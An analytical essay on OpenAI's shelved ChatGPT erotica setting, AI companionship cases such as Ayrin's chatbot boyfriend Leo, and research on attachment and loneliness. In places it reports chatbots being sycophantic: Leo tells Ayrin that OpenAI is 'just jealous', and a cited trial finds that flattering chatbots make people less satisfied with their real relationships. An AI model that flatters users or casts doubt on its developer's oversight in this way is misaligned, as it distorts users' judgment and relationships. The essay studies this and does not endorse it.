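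Tangermann took OpenAI to be comparing its chats to romance novels. The comparison is fair on explicitness, since many romance novels contain sex scenes that ChatGPT would have refused to write. But novels aren't interactive. Attwood's article opens with a woman at a computer typing a sex scene with a stranger who replies line by line, and the exchange is exciting enough to take up most of her morning. Even without pictures, a conversation with ChatGPT would have been closer to this exchange than to a novel.

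Weatherbed points out that Britain's Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornographic images but not for written erotica, so limiting the chats to text could make compliance easier. A text-only chatbot also cannot produce a fake photograph of anyone.

### Why the comparison with Grok is misleading

Users had recently flooded the social network X with pictures of real people, some of them minors, whom Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had digitally undressed. TechSpot reports that the scandal led to bans in some regions and forced xAI to make changes. Axios adds that even after a safety patch, users could still create sexualised images of people without their consent. In March 2026, three teenagers sued xAI, accusing it of allowing child sexual abuse material to spread.

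The people in these pictures had not asked Grok for anything, and some may never have used it. Neither an age check on the user nor a setting that is off by default would have protected them. With Naughty chats, the person who asked for the material would also have been its reader. People can object to both products, but for different reasons, and the word "pornification" makes the two sound like stages of one process.

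Text can also raise this problem. A user could ask for a sex scene about a colleague or a former partner, and the strings do not mention real people. According to Weatherbed, OpenAI was struggling to lift its restrictions while still blocking scenes of non-consensual sex and child abuse. A written fantasy is less dangerous than a convincing fake photograph, because nobody will mistake it for proof that something happened, but it can still humiliate the person it describes if shared. 404 Media raised another question of consent, writing that the training data for such models includes the work of romance novelists, fan-fiction writers and sex workers, whose posts companies had scraped from the web.

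### "First step" as a slippery-slope argument

Someone who makes a slippery-slope argument objects to a step mainly because of where they expect it to lead. Such an argument can be sound, but they have to show that each stage makes the next likely, and Android Authority's headline gave only the beginning and the end. For comparison, an incident monitor run by the OECD classed adult mode as a hazard, not an incident. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) explains that harm was plausible, but the feature was unreleased and had caused none.

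The toggle would lead to a thoroughly pornified ChatGPT only if five things happened: OpenAI released the setting, many people used it, images followed, sex became part of ChatGPT's default behaviour, and the company came to depend on the income. If each were 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent (0.8^5). At 60 per cent each, it would be about 8 per cent. These percentages are invented to illustrate that the full sequence can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

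If "pornification" only means more sexual content, the term would fit once OpenAI released the setting and people used it. OpenAI could also, in principle, come to depend on written erotica without ever adding images.

In February a release looked likely, but OpenAI shelved the plan in March. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that there was still no launch date and that the existing restrictions applied.

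The best evidence of wider use would be figures on how many adults switched the setting on and how many were still using it months later. WildChat suggests there would have been demand. So does Zilan Qian of Oxford University's China Policy Lab's estimate, reported by O'Brien (2025) in *Dating chatbot expert*, that about 29 million people actively use chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding. Neither source shows whether ordinary ChatGPT users would have tried the setting once out of curiosity or made a habit of it.

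**Images.** Strings about pictures would support this step, as would a change to OpenAI's rules on sexual images. ChatGPT could already speak and make pictures, and Qian told O'Brien that she expected "voice, text, visual" if the company took this route. The principle "Treat adult users like adults" is also a good argument for allowing images, because an adult who may read a scene can presumably look at a drawing of it. A natural place to stop would be images of real people, since the user cannot consent on their behalf. OpenAI had ruled out deepfakes in 2024.

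Showing **a sexual default** would require evidence that ChatGPT raised sex with people who had not asked, or that OpenAI planned to switch the setting on for every adult. The February strings and Altman's remarks both suggest otherwise. But such a default could arise without a deliberate decision. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi.ai, told O'Brien that its chatbots are not designed for sex, but that a platonic relationship with one might become romantic.

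**Commercial dependence** would show in OpenAI's accounts if a large share of subscribers came for the erotica and withdrawing it caused a substantial loss of revenue. The feature never launched, so no such figures exist. The closest case in O'Brien's report is Civitai, a site for AI-generated art that chose to allow mature content from the start. It became a hub for AI pornography, including fake images of celebrities. Under pressure from credit card processors and a new American law on non-consensual images, Civitai blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025, and engagement dropped.

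Civitai is evidence for both sides. The drop suggests that a business can come to rely on sexual material, but the company still moved away from it. Commercial interests can also lead a company to drop sexual material, as they did at the Finnish cable company that carried Rakel Liekki's show. Nikunen and Paasonen report that it censored the sexual content and ended its contract with the channel, partly because the programmes were damaging its image and partly because they were drawing customers away from its own pay-per-view films.

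OpenAI's own record is a better argument for the slippery slope. In May 2024, its rules still called for refusing the steamy train story. Anyone who predicted then that one concession would lead to another would have been right twice by the end of 2025. Android Authority called the toggle the "first" step and so left out the earlier steps that would have supported its case.

### The case for permission

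Altman defended the plan the day after announcing it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him as writing that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" and that allowing people a lot of freedom in how they use AI is part of its mission. He said OpenAI would still refuse content that harms others and would respond appropriately to users in a mental-health crisis. Altman compared the new boundary to the one society draws around R-rated films. The comparison is loose because American cinemas admit children to R-rated films if an adult goes with them. Musk made the same comparison when describing what Grok's image and video generator may produce.

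A stronger argument than the one about films is that an adult who asks for a sex scene in private and reads it alone harms no one else. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain adults to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. Bookshops sell explicit novels to adults without asking why they want them, and anyone who would forbid ChatGPT to write the same scene has to explain why a chatbot should be treated differently.

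The word "elected" matters in Altman's reply. Refusing to allow erotic chats is also a moral decision, and a company with so many users applies it to all of them at once, though they didn't vote for the people who wrote the rule. Some opponents did want the rule to apply to every adult. 404 Media reports that the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American anti-pornography group, declared that nobody, including adults, should be allowed to do erotic roleplay with chatbots.

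Written erotica also has no performers, so it avoids one of the most serious and common objections to filmed pornography, which is about how producers treat them. Sex is an ordinary subject for fiction, and an assistant that avoids it partway through a chapter is less useful to a novelist. Users made this complaint in an OpenAI forum thread titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, where they told the company to "Stop Sterilizing Art" and introduce an age-verified adult mode. Some readers also use erotica to find out what they like, or to enjoy imagining something they would never want to do.

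Another concern is shame. Paasonen draws on the anthropologist Don Kulick's account of "good sex" in Sweden as sex between two consenting equals in an established relationship, without money or play at domination. She argues that this ideal allows a cheerful public conversation about sex while marking other tastes as unacceptable or even pathological. People with those tastes may have particular reason to value private text they can read without being judged. A warning about pornification that doesn't specify a harm can sound to them like the same disapproval.

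### What consent does not settle

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object to the product, because allowing adults to read erotica doesn't settle how a company should design the chatbot that writes it. Similarly, many countries let adults gamble but regulate how fast a slot machine may spin, since agreeing to play gives the player no say in the machine's design.

OpenAI makes many such decisions about ChatGPT, including whether it ends a scene or offers another, what it remembers for next time and how it responds when the user wants to stop. OpenAI can also change all of this after the user has switched the setting on, whereas a novel stays the same after the reader buys it. The businessman Mark Cuban made a related point, writing that "We just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). People can hardly give informed consent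 to a risk that nobody has measured. OpenAI later seemed to concede some of this when it told the Financial Times that it would wait for long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*.

The Quint's *AI, Sex, and Loopholes* is blunter and calls "treating adults like adults" a commercial strategy to keep users talking and paying. A profit motive alone proves little, because bookshops also sell erotica for profit. It matters if the company earns more when people stay longer, because it then has a reason to design for long sessions whether or not they help the user. Amanda Askell had a similar worry about romantic relationships with AI, which she said would make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company".

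Altman had accepted the general point two months before the announcement, when he said on an August 2025 podcast that OpenAI could do things that would increase growth and time spent in ChatGPT but be out of line with users' long-term interests. Asked for an example, he said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Users might well have wanted the avatar, and he was proud of not building it. He did not contradict himself in October, because text on request is a different product from an avatar. But the two differ largely in design, which is what the critics are writing about.

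The condition "when you ask" means the user has to ask first, but the strings don't show how much of a conversation one request would cover. OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT to treat a request in the first message as permission for everything that followed, or to return to its usual manner once the scene ended.

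## How an assistant could become a companion

The setting that Android Authority found would have changed what ChatGPT was allowed to write, but some coverage framed it as a change in ChatGPT's relationship with its users, from assistant to companion. Android Authority used the phrase "more than just friends", and two days later Claire wrote of people who use chatbots as an "emotional outlet" and expect them to act as "intimate partners". Çıtak, however, treated the leak as a story about content policy and mentioned neither friends nor partners.

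Before the leak, Becher (2025) had already linked sexual content to companionship in *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*, writing that AI was "increasingly being marketed as a companion". *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), an academic study of people who have ChatGPT as a companion, makes the same connection. It cites OpenAI's plan for mature content as a sign that technology companies were legitimizing such companionship.

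OpenAI had given them some reason to think so. On 13 May 2024, when the company released GPT-4o, Altman posted the single word "her" on X, as the Institute of Network Cultures (2026) recounts. *Her* is a 2013 film in which a lonely man and his AI assistant develop an intimate relationship. Altman's October 2025 post about erotica also promised a friendlier personality. The timing of the leak probably mattered too, because Android Authority published its find 13 days after the date OpenAI had set for retiring GPT-4o, when users' grief over that model was still recent news.

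### Two separate controls

A content permission determines which requests a chatbot refuses. The features that make a chatbot feel like a partner, such as memory and affectionate language, affect every conversation, including those about tax or homework. A company can therefore offer either without the other. For example, a chatbot with no memory could write an explicit scene, and one that never mentions sex could still greet the same person as "darling" every morning.

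*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. One rule tightens the limits on explicit sexual content, and another bars the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan, a critic of the company, considers this an admission that OpenAI can switch off such behaviour and chooses to leave it on for adults. Whatever its motive, OpenAI evidently thinks it can regulate declarations of affection separately from sexual content.

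### What makes a chatbot feel like a partner

The best-known case is Ayrin, a woman the New York Times identified by the name she uses in online communities. In *She Is in Love With ChatGPT*, Hill (2025) reports that Ayrin signed up in the summer of 2024, at 27, and asked ChatGPT to respond as her boyfriend. It named itself Leo. Ayrin was studying nursing abroad while her husband, Joe, lived thousands of miles away in the United States. She had quickly made friends in her new town, so she doesn't fit the stereotype of a person with nobody to talk to.

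A stable personality gives the user a recognisable character to return to. ChatGPT produces that character from its training, the user's instructions and the conversation so far, so the character can change when any of these change. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners, and found members working hard to keep their partners consistent. One member advised others to ask the chatbot to describe its own style, then save the description and reuse it whenever the tone drifted. Some people run the same character on more than one company's chatbot. Storm, a woman interviewed in BU News Service's *Are AI relationships misunderstood?*, runs her partner Zeke on both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

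Memory lets the character seem to know the user. Ayrin's conversations with Leo could last only about a week because the model's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, was around 30,000 words. The next Leo would know the outline of the relationship but not the details, so an imaginary blonde came back as a brunette. Ayrin grieved each time as if after a breakup, and she told a co-worker that she would pay $1,000 a month for a Leo with unlimited memory. Yet by January 2025 she was on version 20, and her attachment had survived 19 of these losses. A bond can therefore form and last without good memory, though good memory probably deepens it.

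Chatbots are agreeable partly because of how they are trained. People rate a model's answers, and Hill explains that this tends to make chatbots sycophantic, giving people the answers they want to hear. When Ayrin told Leo about a report that OpenAI was worried about users' emotional reliance, Leo suggested that the company was "just jealous of what we've got". But one member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described a chatbot that turned down a marriage proposal before relenting, and Leo once told Ayrin that a sexual fantasy of hers was unhealthy. Leo said this only after Ayrin had complained that the fantasy was hurting her, so it may still have been agreeing with her.

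Users could talk to ChatGPT at almost any time of day. Ayrin chatted with it during breaks at work and between exercises at the gym, spending more than 20 hours a week on it and, in one week, 56. Another woman in Hill's report, in her 40s, began using ChatGPT while recovering from surgery at home. She had many friends and a supportive husband, but they could not answer her messages while they were at work. How much people could use ChatGPT also depended on what they paid. Ayrin soon used up the free allowance, moved to a $20 monthly plan and later paid $200 a month.

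Voice adds cues that people associate with a living speaker. ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, introduced in 2024, sighed and paused for breath. The New York Times reported that outside testers thanked the chatbot more often when using voice mode and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. During a live demonstration, the voice became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound. When the voice changed, some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI felt they had a different partner. Ayrin preferred to type, though she liked murmuring to Leo as she fell asleep.

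A chatbot can also encourage more talk by ending a reply with a question or an offer. After a colleague showed Ayrin pornography during a night shift, Leo offered sympathy and added "I'm here for you" if she needed to talk. A good friend might have written the same, so it is hard to tell an attempt to prolong the conversation from ordinary kindness. A company can go further and have the chatbot write first. ChatGPT Pulse does this for practical purposes. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes it as a system for personalised updates based on a user's chats and connected apps. It is unclear how much such messages add to attachment, since a user who is already attached needs little prompting.

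### What sex adds to the bond

People usually become closer when one reveals something private and the other responds with understanding, because this makes the next disclosure easier. Sexual wishes are among what people hide most carefully, so an accepting reply can mean a great deal. Ayrin had a fetish that she had never felt entirely comfortable asking human partners to indulge. Leo went along with it, and she felt jealous of women she knew were imaginary. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Hill that people share private information more readily with a bot than with another person.

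A user may also stay with a chatbot that remembers the disclosure to avoid the embarrassment of explaining it again. And if nobody else knows the secret, perhaps no friend or partner can take the chatbot's place in that part of the user's life.

With an official setting, ChatGPT would also have refused less often. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI complained that it "pretty much won't go any further than a kiss". Another, after ten months of what they called a happy marriage, could not stop crying when the chatbot rejected an expression of feeling for the first time. Naughty chats might have removed one cause of distress for people already in such relationships and also strengthened their attachment.

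Sexual use doesn't have to lead to attachment, though. Joe compared his wife's chats to an erotic novel, and someone can read a scene and close the app as they would a book. It's unclear from Ayrin's story how much the sex contributed to her attachment. She asked for a boyfriend at the start, and the chats were tame for the first few weeks but became explicit over time, despite OpenAI's rules.

Other cases show more clearly that a bond can begin without sex. BBC Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* describes Vera, a 44-year-old from Massachusetts who started using AI in 2023 for small tasks such as calculating the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude had declared their love for each other. She said she had not set out to find a companion and that "it just kind of happened".

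Pataranutaporn and colleagues found many similar stories in 1,506 of the community's top-ranked posts. In 10.2 per cent of the posts, the relationship had begun unintentionally, most often through practical work, while in 6.5 per cent the user had deliberately looked for a companion. The researchers conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", which is too strong, because only 16.7 per cent of the posts described how the relationship began, and nearly two in five of those described a deliberate start. Members also have a reason to stress that they weren't looking for a companion, since admitting it could make them seem lonely or desperate. Still, a good number of people apparently started using the assistant for work and later formed a relationship with it.

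Sex is also a fairly small part of what these users write about in public. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used several language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities for AI companions. In the 970 posts that focused on relationships, about 46 per cent of the discussion was about companionship, about 46 per cent was about romance, and 8 per cent was sexual content. The private share may be higher, because people who describe a romance to strangers may not describe their sex life.

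### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February provides a larger test of what people were attached to. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that users found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold by comparison, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. One user wrote that every model could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Some tried to build their own copies through the API, which lets developers use a model in their own software.

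The protesters feared losing GPT-4o's manner of speaking. Users of the newer models could choose a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth, but for the protesters this did not reproduce the character they knew, and permission to write erotica would not have restored it either. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such users were losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend. During a live podcast with Altman, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving. Altman remarked that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

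The number of people affected is uncertain. OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. Some may simply have preferred the model's prose. But OpenAI had restricted GPT-4o to paying customers in August 2025, so the figure leaves out anyone who had been attached to it on a free account and could not afford to subscribe. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote about applying for 13-hour work shifts to pay for access.

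### "More than just 'smut'"

Some people with AI partners wanted adult mode for more than explicit scenes. After OpenAI delayed the feature, Gutierrez Chavez wrote in the Fast Company article *People in romantic relationships with AI want more than just 'smut'* that some of these users "just want to have grownup conversations". Gutierrez Chavez describes the October promise of erotica as especially enticing to people attached to GPT-4o. For them, the warmer personality and the looser rules belonged together, because an affectionate partner who breaks off at every adult subject is frustrating. The companionship frame describes their hopes quite well, but it is less accurate for a novelist who wants help with a chapter.

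Android Authority had dismissed such relationships with the words "or worse". Storm, the woman with a partner called Zeke, thinks this kind of stigma is largely sexism. She compares it to the old fear that "novels are going to turn women into idiots" who cannot tell fiction from reality. Her comparison is a reason to be wary of treating contempt as evidence, though it doesn't show that the relationships are harmless.

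The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2026) made the most ambitious companionship claim. It argued that adult mode "was never really about erotica" and that the real aim was a ChatGPT that "feels like a relationship", with erotica as one component. Its main evidence was OpenAI's explanation that it had delayed the March launch to work first on intelligence, personality and making ChatGPT more proactive. The Next Web read that list as a description of the real product.

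This argument has some merit. A personality and a habit of starting conversations are both features of a companion, and Altman had announced the personality and the erotica in one post. But the delay also counts against the argument, because if OpenAI postponed erotica to work on personality, it could evidently build one without the other and thought the erotica less urgent. Android Authority reported the same priorities in March as ordinary product work. "Proactive" could describe a chatbot that says it misses the user, or one that reminds them about a dentist's appointment. The Next Web also wrote on 2 April that OpenAI was "about to release" the feature, a week after news that the company had shelved it.

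Despite these objections, a more modest claim holds. OpenAI was developing several features that produce companionship, and it kept developing them whether or not adults could ask for a sex scene.

### How many people use chatbots this way

Studies of chat logs have found that companionship makes up a small share of use. In September 2025 OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presented what the company called the largest study of consumer use so far, by the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. Software sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic, without researchers reading them. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role play for 0.4 per cent. The sample excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, a group that may well include some of the users with the most intimate conversations.

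Topic labels also miss much of what a companion does. Leo quizzed Ayrin on anatomy for her nursing exams and advised her on what to eat. A topic classifier would probably label the first as tutoring and the second as health, though for Ayrin both were time with her boyfriend.

Anthropic published a similar study of Claude in June 2025. Its software classified 2.9 per cent of roughly 4.5 million conversations as ones in which people sought emotional support, advice or company. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5 per cent, and romantic or sexual role play less than 0.1 per cent. Many people use Claude for work, and Anthropic's rules prohibited sexually explicit content, so the figures don't transfer easily to ChatGPT. The researchers also noticed that long conversations about a personal problem sometimes turned into companionship, much as Vera described.

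*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 29 November 2026 based on a document from an OpenAI employee. About 15 per cent of conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. That is around 7 per cent of all conversations, which looks far higher than the 1.9 per cent of messages in the earlier study. Use may have grown, but the studies also counted different units and probably defined their categories differently.

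Most of that 7 per cent is probably not companionship. The Times followed Kyle, a hedge-fund worker who used chatbots to find a human partner. He had them polish his dating profile and interpret messages from the people he was seeing. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gave the same 15 per cent and called the chatbot a "personal guru", which describes Kyle's use better than "partner" does.

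The Reddit studies instead start with people who already talk about AI partners. Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues examined, 36.7 per cent mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6 per cent for Character.AI and 1.6 per cent for Replika, two services known for companion chatbots. This is good evidence that people form such relationships with a general assistant, but it can't show how common they are among ChatGPT's users. Replika's share may also be low partly because its users have their own forum. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts, and its labels showed only moderate agreement with a second model's. *Technically Love* (2026) searched a wider range of Reddit communities for people describing their own AI romances, but still missed everyone who keeps the relationship secret.

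In *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, lilyofarrell cites the Guardian for a survey finding that 33 per cent of Generation Z and 23 per cent of millennials have interacted with a romantic AI companion. "Interacted with" could cover anything from a committed relationship to trying one for five minutes.

### Why the figures are so far apart

A survey of this kind and a chat log can give different figures and both be correct, because the survey measures how many people have ever done something and the log measures its share of all messages. Suppose that 1,000 people each send 1,000 messages a year, and that a third of them try a romantic chat once, for ten messages. The survey would find that 33 per cent had done it, while the log would show about 3,300 romantic messages out of a million, or 0.3 per cent. Heavy users raise the share in the log, since one person like Ayrin can produce as many messages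 as dozens of casual users.

Estimates of how common intimate role play is depend as much on the service studied as on the method. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* describes a study of Character.AI based on Reddit discussions and data on over 5.7 million of the service's chatbots. The researchers identified intimate role play as one of the two dominant uses. Results can differ even between logs from the same company's models. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role play was the second most common use, whereas all games and role play made up 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's study. The difference is less surprising if the million logs are those of WildChat, whose users needed no account.

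The Next Web put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so if even one user in a thousand treated it as a companion, that would be more than 800,000 people. To find the real number, OpenAI would have to follow accounts over several months and look at how people address the chatbot, whatever the topic.

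## What is known about attachment and harm

A month before Android Authority's find, *ChatGPT's erotica rollout raises concerns over safety and ethics* (Clarke, 2026), in the Observer, reported that critics feared erotica in ChatGPT could intensify emotional reliance among vulnerable people. Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for support so much that it harms a person's wellbeing, relationships or duties. In March, Psychiatric Times' clinical commentary *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026) extended the worry to romance chatbots in general, which it described as turning loneliness into attachment. It opened with the example of Yurina Noguchi, a woman in Japan who held a wedding with an AI version of a video game character displayed on her phone.

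The fear is that sexual or romantic chat deepens a user's attachment to the chatbot. That attachment would then replace other people or make the user too ready to believe what the chatbot writes, harming people who were already lonely or unwell. Any of these steps might not happen. For example, a user might become very attached and still see friends as often as before.

Researchers have tested some of the possible links between chatbots, attachment and harm in randomised trials. These trials assign participants to different chatbots at random, so any difference between the groups at the end is probably due to the chatbot. They provide evidence about emotional conversation, but none was designed to test erotica.

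### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They divided participants into nine groups, each combining one way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one kind of subject (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). One personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for, and one non-personal prompt was about how historical events had shaped modern technology.

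Average loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, had caused either change.

The comparison between conversation topics is more useful. People given personal prompts ended the trial slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03, with loneliness on a four-point scale), but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.06 lower, on a five-point scale). The second result goes against the idea that personal conversation makes people more dependent. It is weak evidence about romance, though, because a daily gratitude exercise is very different from a relationship with a chatbot boyfriend such as Leo.

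OpenAI planned its erotica as text only, which may not be safer than voice. In the trial, people who typed became more dependent than people who used the expressive voice, by 0.11 on the same scale. They also revealed more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking aloud. However, the researchers compared people who had spent equal time with ChatGPT, and the voices led people to spend longer, about six minutes a day against four for text. Adjusting for time, which the treatment changed, makes the comparison less trustworthy than one would expect from a randomized trial.

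In the trial, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, found a similar pattern among ordinary users. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as pet names or requests for support, without anyone reading them. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 people, some from a random sample of voice users and others who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on a particular day. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, while a small number produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversation. The heaviest users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either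 group did. People chose whether to answer the survey, so its results may not hold for users in general.

### Why heavy use does not show the cause

Participants in the four-week trial were randomly assigned conversation topics, but they chose whether to stop after five minutes. The heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, but people who were already lonely may also have chosen to talk longer. Something else, such as an illness that kept a person at home, could also have caused both.

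Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each participant was at the start, but that does not account for what happened afterwards. If a participant's partner moved out in the second week, that person might well have talked to ChatGPT more and been lonelier by the fourth, and the analysis would have counted this as a link between heavy use and loneliness. The influence can also run both ways, with a lonely person turning to a chatbot, going out less and becoming lonelier still.

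Following people for longer helps only a little. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to be using them more intensively, and more for companionship, at the end. People with heavier use at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people with less in-person contact had lower wellbeing. This is the pattern that displacement would produce. But the researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so a user who had lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI would look the same in the data. The effect that ran through lost contact was also small, at about 0.02 of a standard deviation in wellbeing for each standard deviation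 of chatbot use. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread.)

### Chatbots designed to seek a relationship

Researchers can avoid the problem by controlling how the chatbot behaves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that did this with 2,028 adults. The researchers altered Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a chosen direction when added to its internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

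Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

The warmer versions increased attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to them felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, about 10 points better understood, and almost 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future than people who talked to the colder versions. People also rated the warmer versions as more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

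Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting and fell at the warmest one, where people may have found the chatbot's displays of feeling off-putting. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth and found that they were getting warmer. A typical model from 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to the setting that produced the most attachment.

Emotional subjects increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with politics. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. This seems to conflict with the MIT finding that personal prompts lowered dependence, but the studies used different comparison groups. Few people take their troubles to a chatbot they know from debating policy, whereas the MIT comparison group chose their own topics and could talk about themselves. The MIT questionnaire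 also covered distress and need, which are more serious than taking advice.

I would not expect four weeks of short chats to change anyone's health very much, and they didn't.

The average difference in emotional health between the warmer and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus about 0.05. Participants who discussed emotional matters finished 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics.

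Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of participants grew sadder at each parting while enjoying the chatbot less. They estimate that a warm chatbot used for emotional conversation produces one more such case for every 11 people than a cold one used for politics. They call the pattern a sign of dependency forming, which is a strong term for trends in ratings over a month. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can create attachment, but much weaker evidence that the attachment is harmful.

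A smaller trial tested a real companion app, Replika. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika every day for three weeks with others who played word games such as Wordle. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that the 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. A trial of this size can easily miss a small effect. The researchers had also asked the Replika group not to disclose sensitive information, which probably limited the intimacy that critics worry about.

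### Whether chatbots take the place of people

The best evidence on displacement comes from an experiment that took chatbots away from regular users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026).

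Loneliness fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which also reported more contact with people in person. This difference is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had kept using AI would be lonelier about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The difference remained two weeks after the block ended among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not improve.

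Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable. Even so, the experiment avoids the problem of lonely people choosing to use chatbots more, and it suggests that using ChatGPT makes people slightly lonelier.

Romance can hardly be the main reason, since about 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2 per cent of the topics in their conversations. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into ChatGPT. Even an assistant used for spreadsheet questions may therefore replace a few of its user's conversations with other people, although the companionship frame implies that an assistant is harmless until it becomes a partner.

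People who had held an account for longer benefited more from the break, but people who spent more time using ChatGPT each day did not. This second finding makes it harder to treat the MIT result as proof that long sessions cause loneliness.

A chatbot might also make time with other people less satisfying without reducing how much of it someone has. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. Participants discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one or one that challenged them, while a further group had no chatbot. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent no less time with other people.

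The researchers attribute this to the sycophantic chatbot making people feel almost as understood as friends and family did. In another of their experiments, 54.6 per cent of participants who tried all three styles chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that lets users pick the style they like best may therefore end up supplying a lot of flattery.

### Studies that found less loneliness

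Other researchers have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) proposes that companion chatbots help mainly by making people feel heard, more than by being quick or knowledgeable. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of older people in Guangzhou, China, found that those who used AI for company were less lonely, but that among these users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The survey questioned people only once, so, like the studies of heavy use, it can't separate cause from effect.

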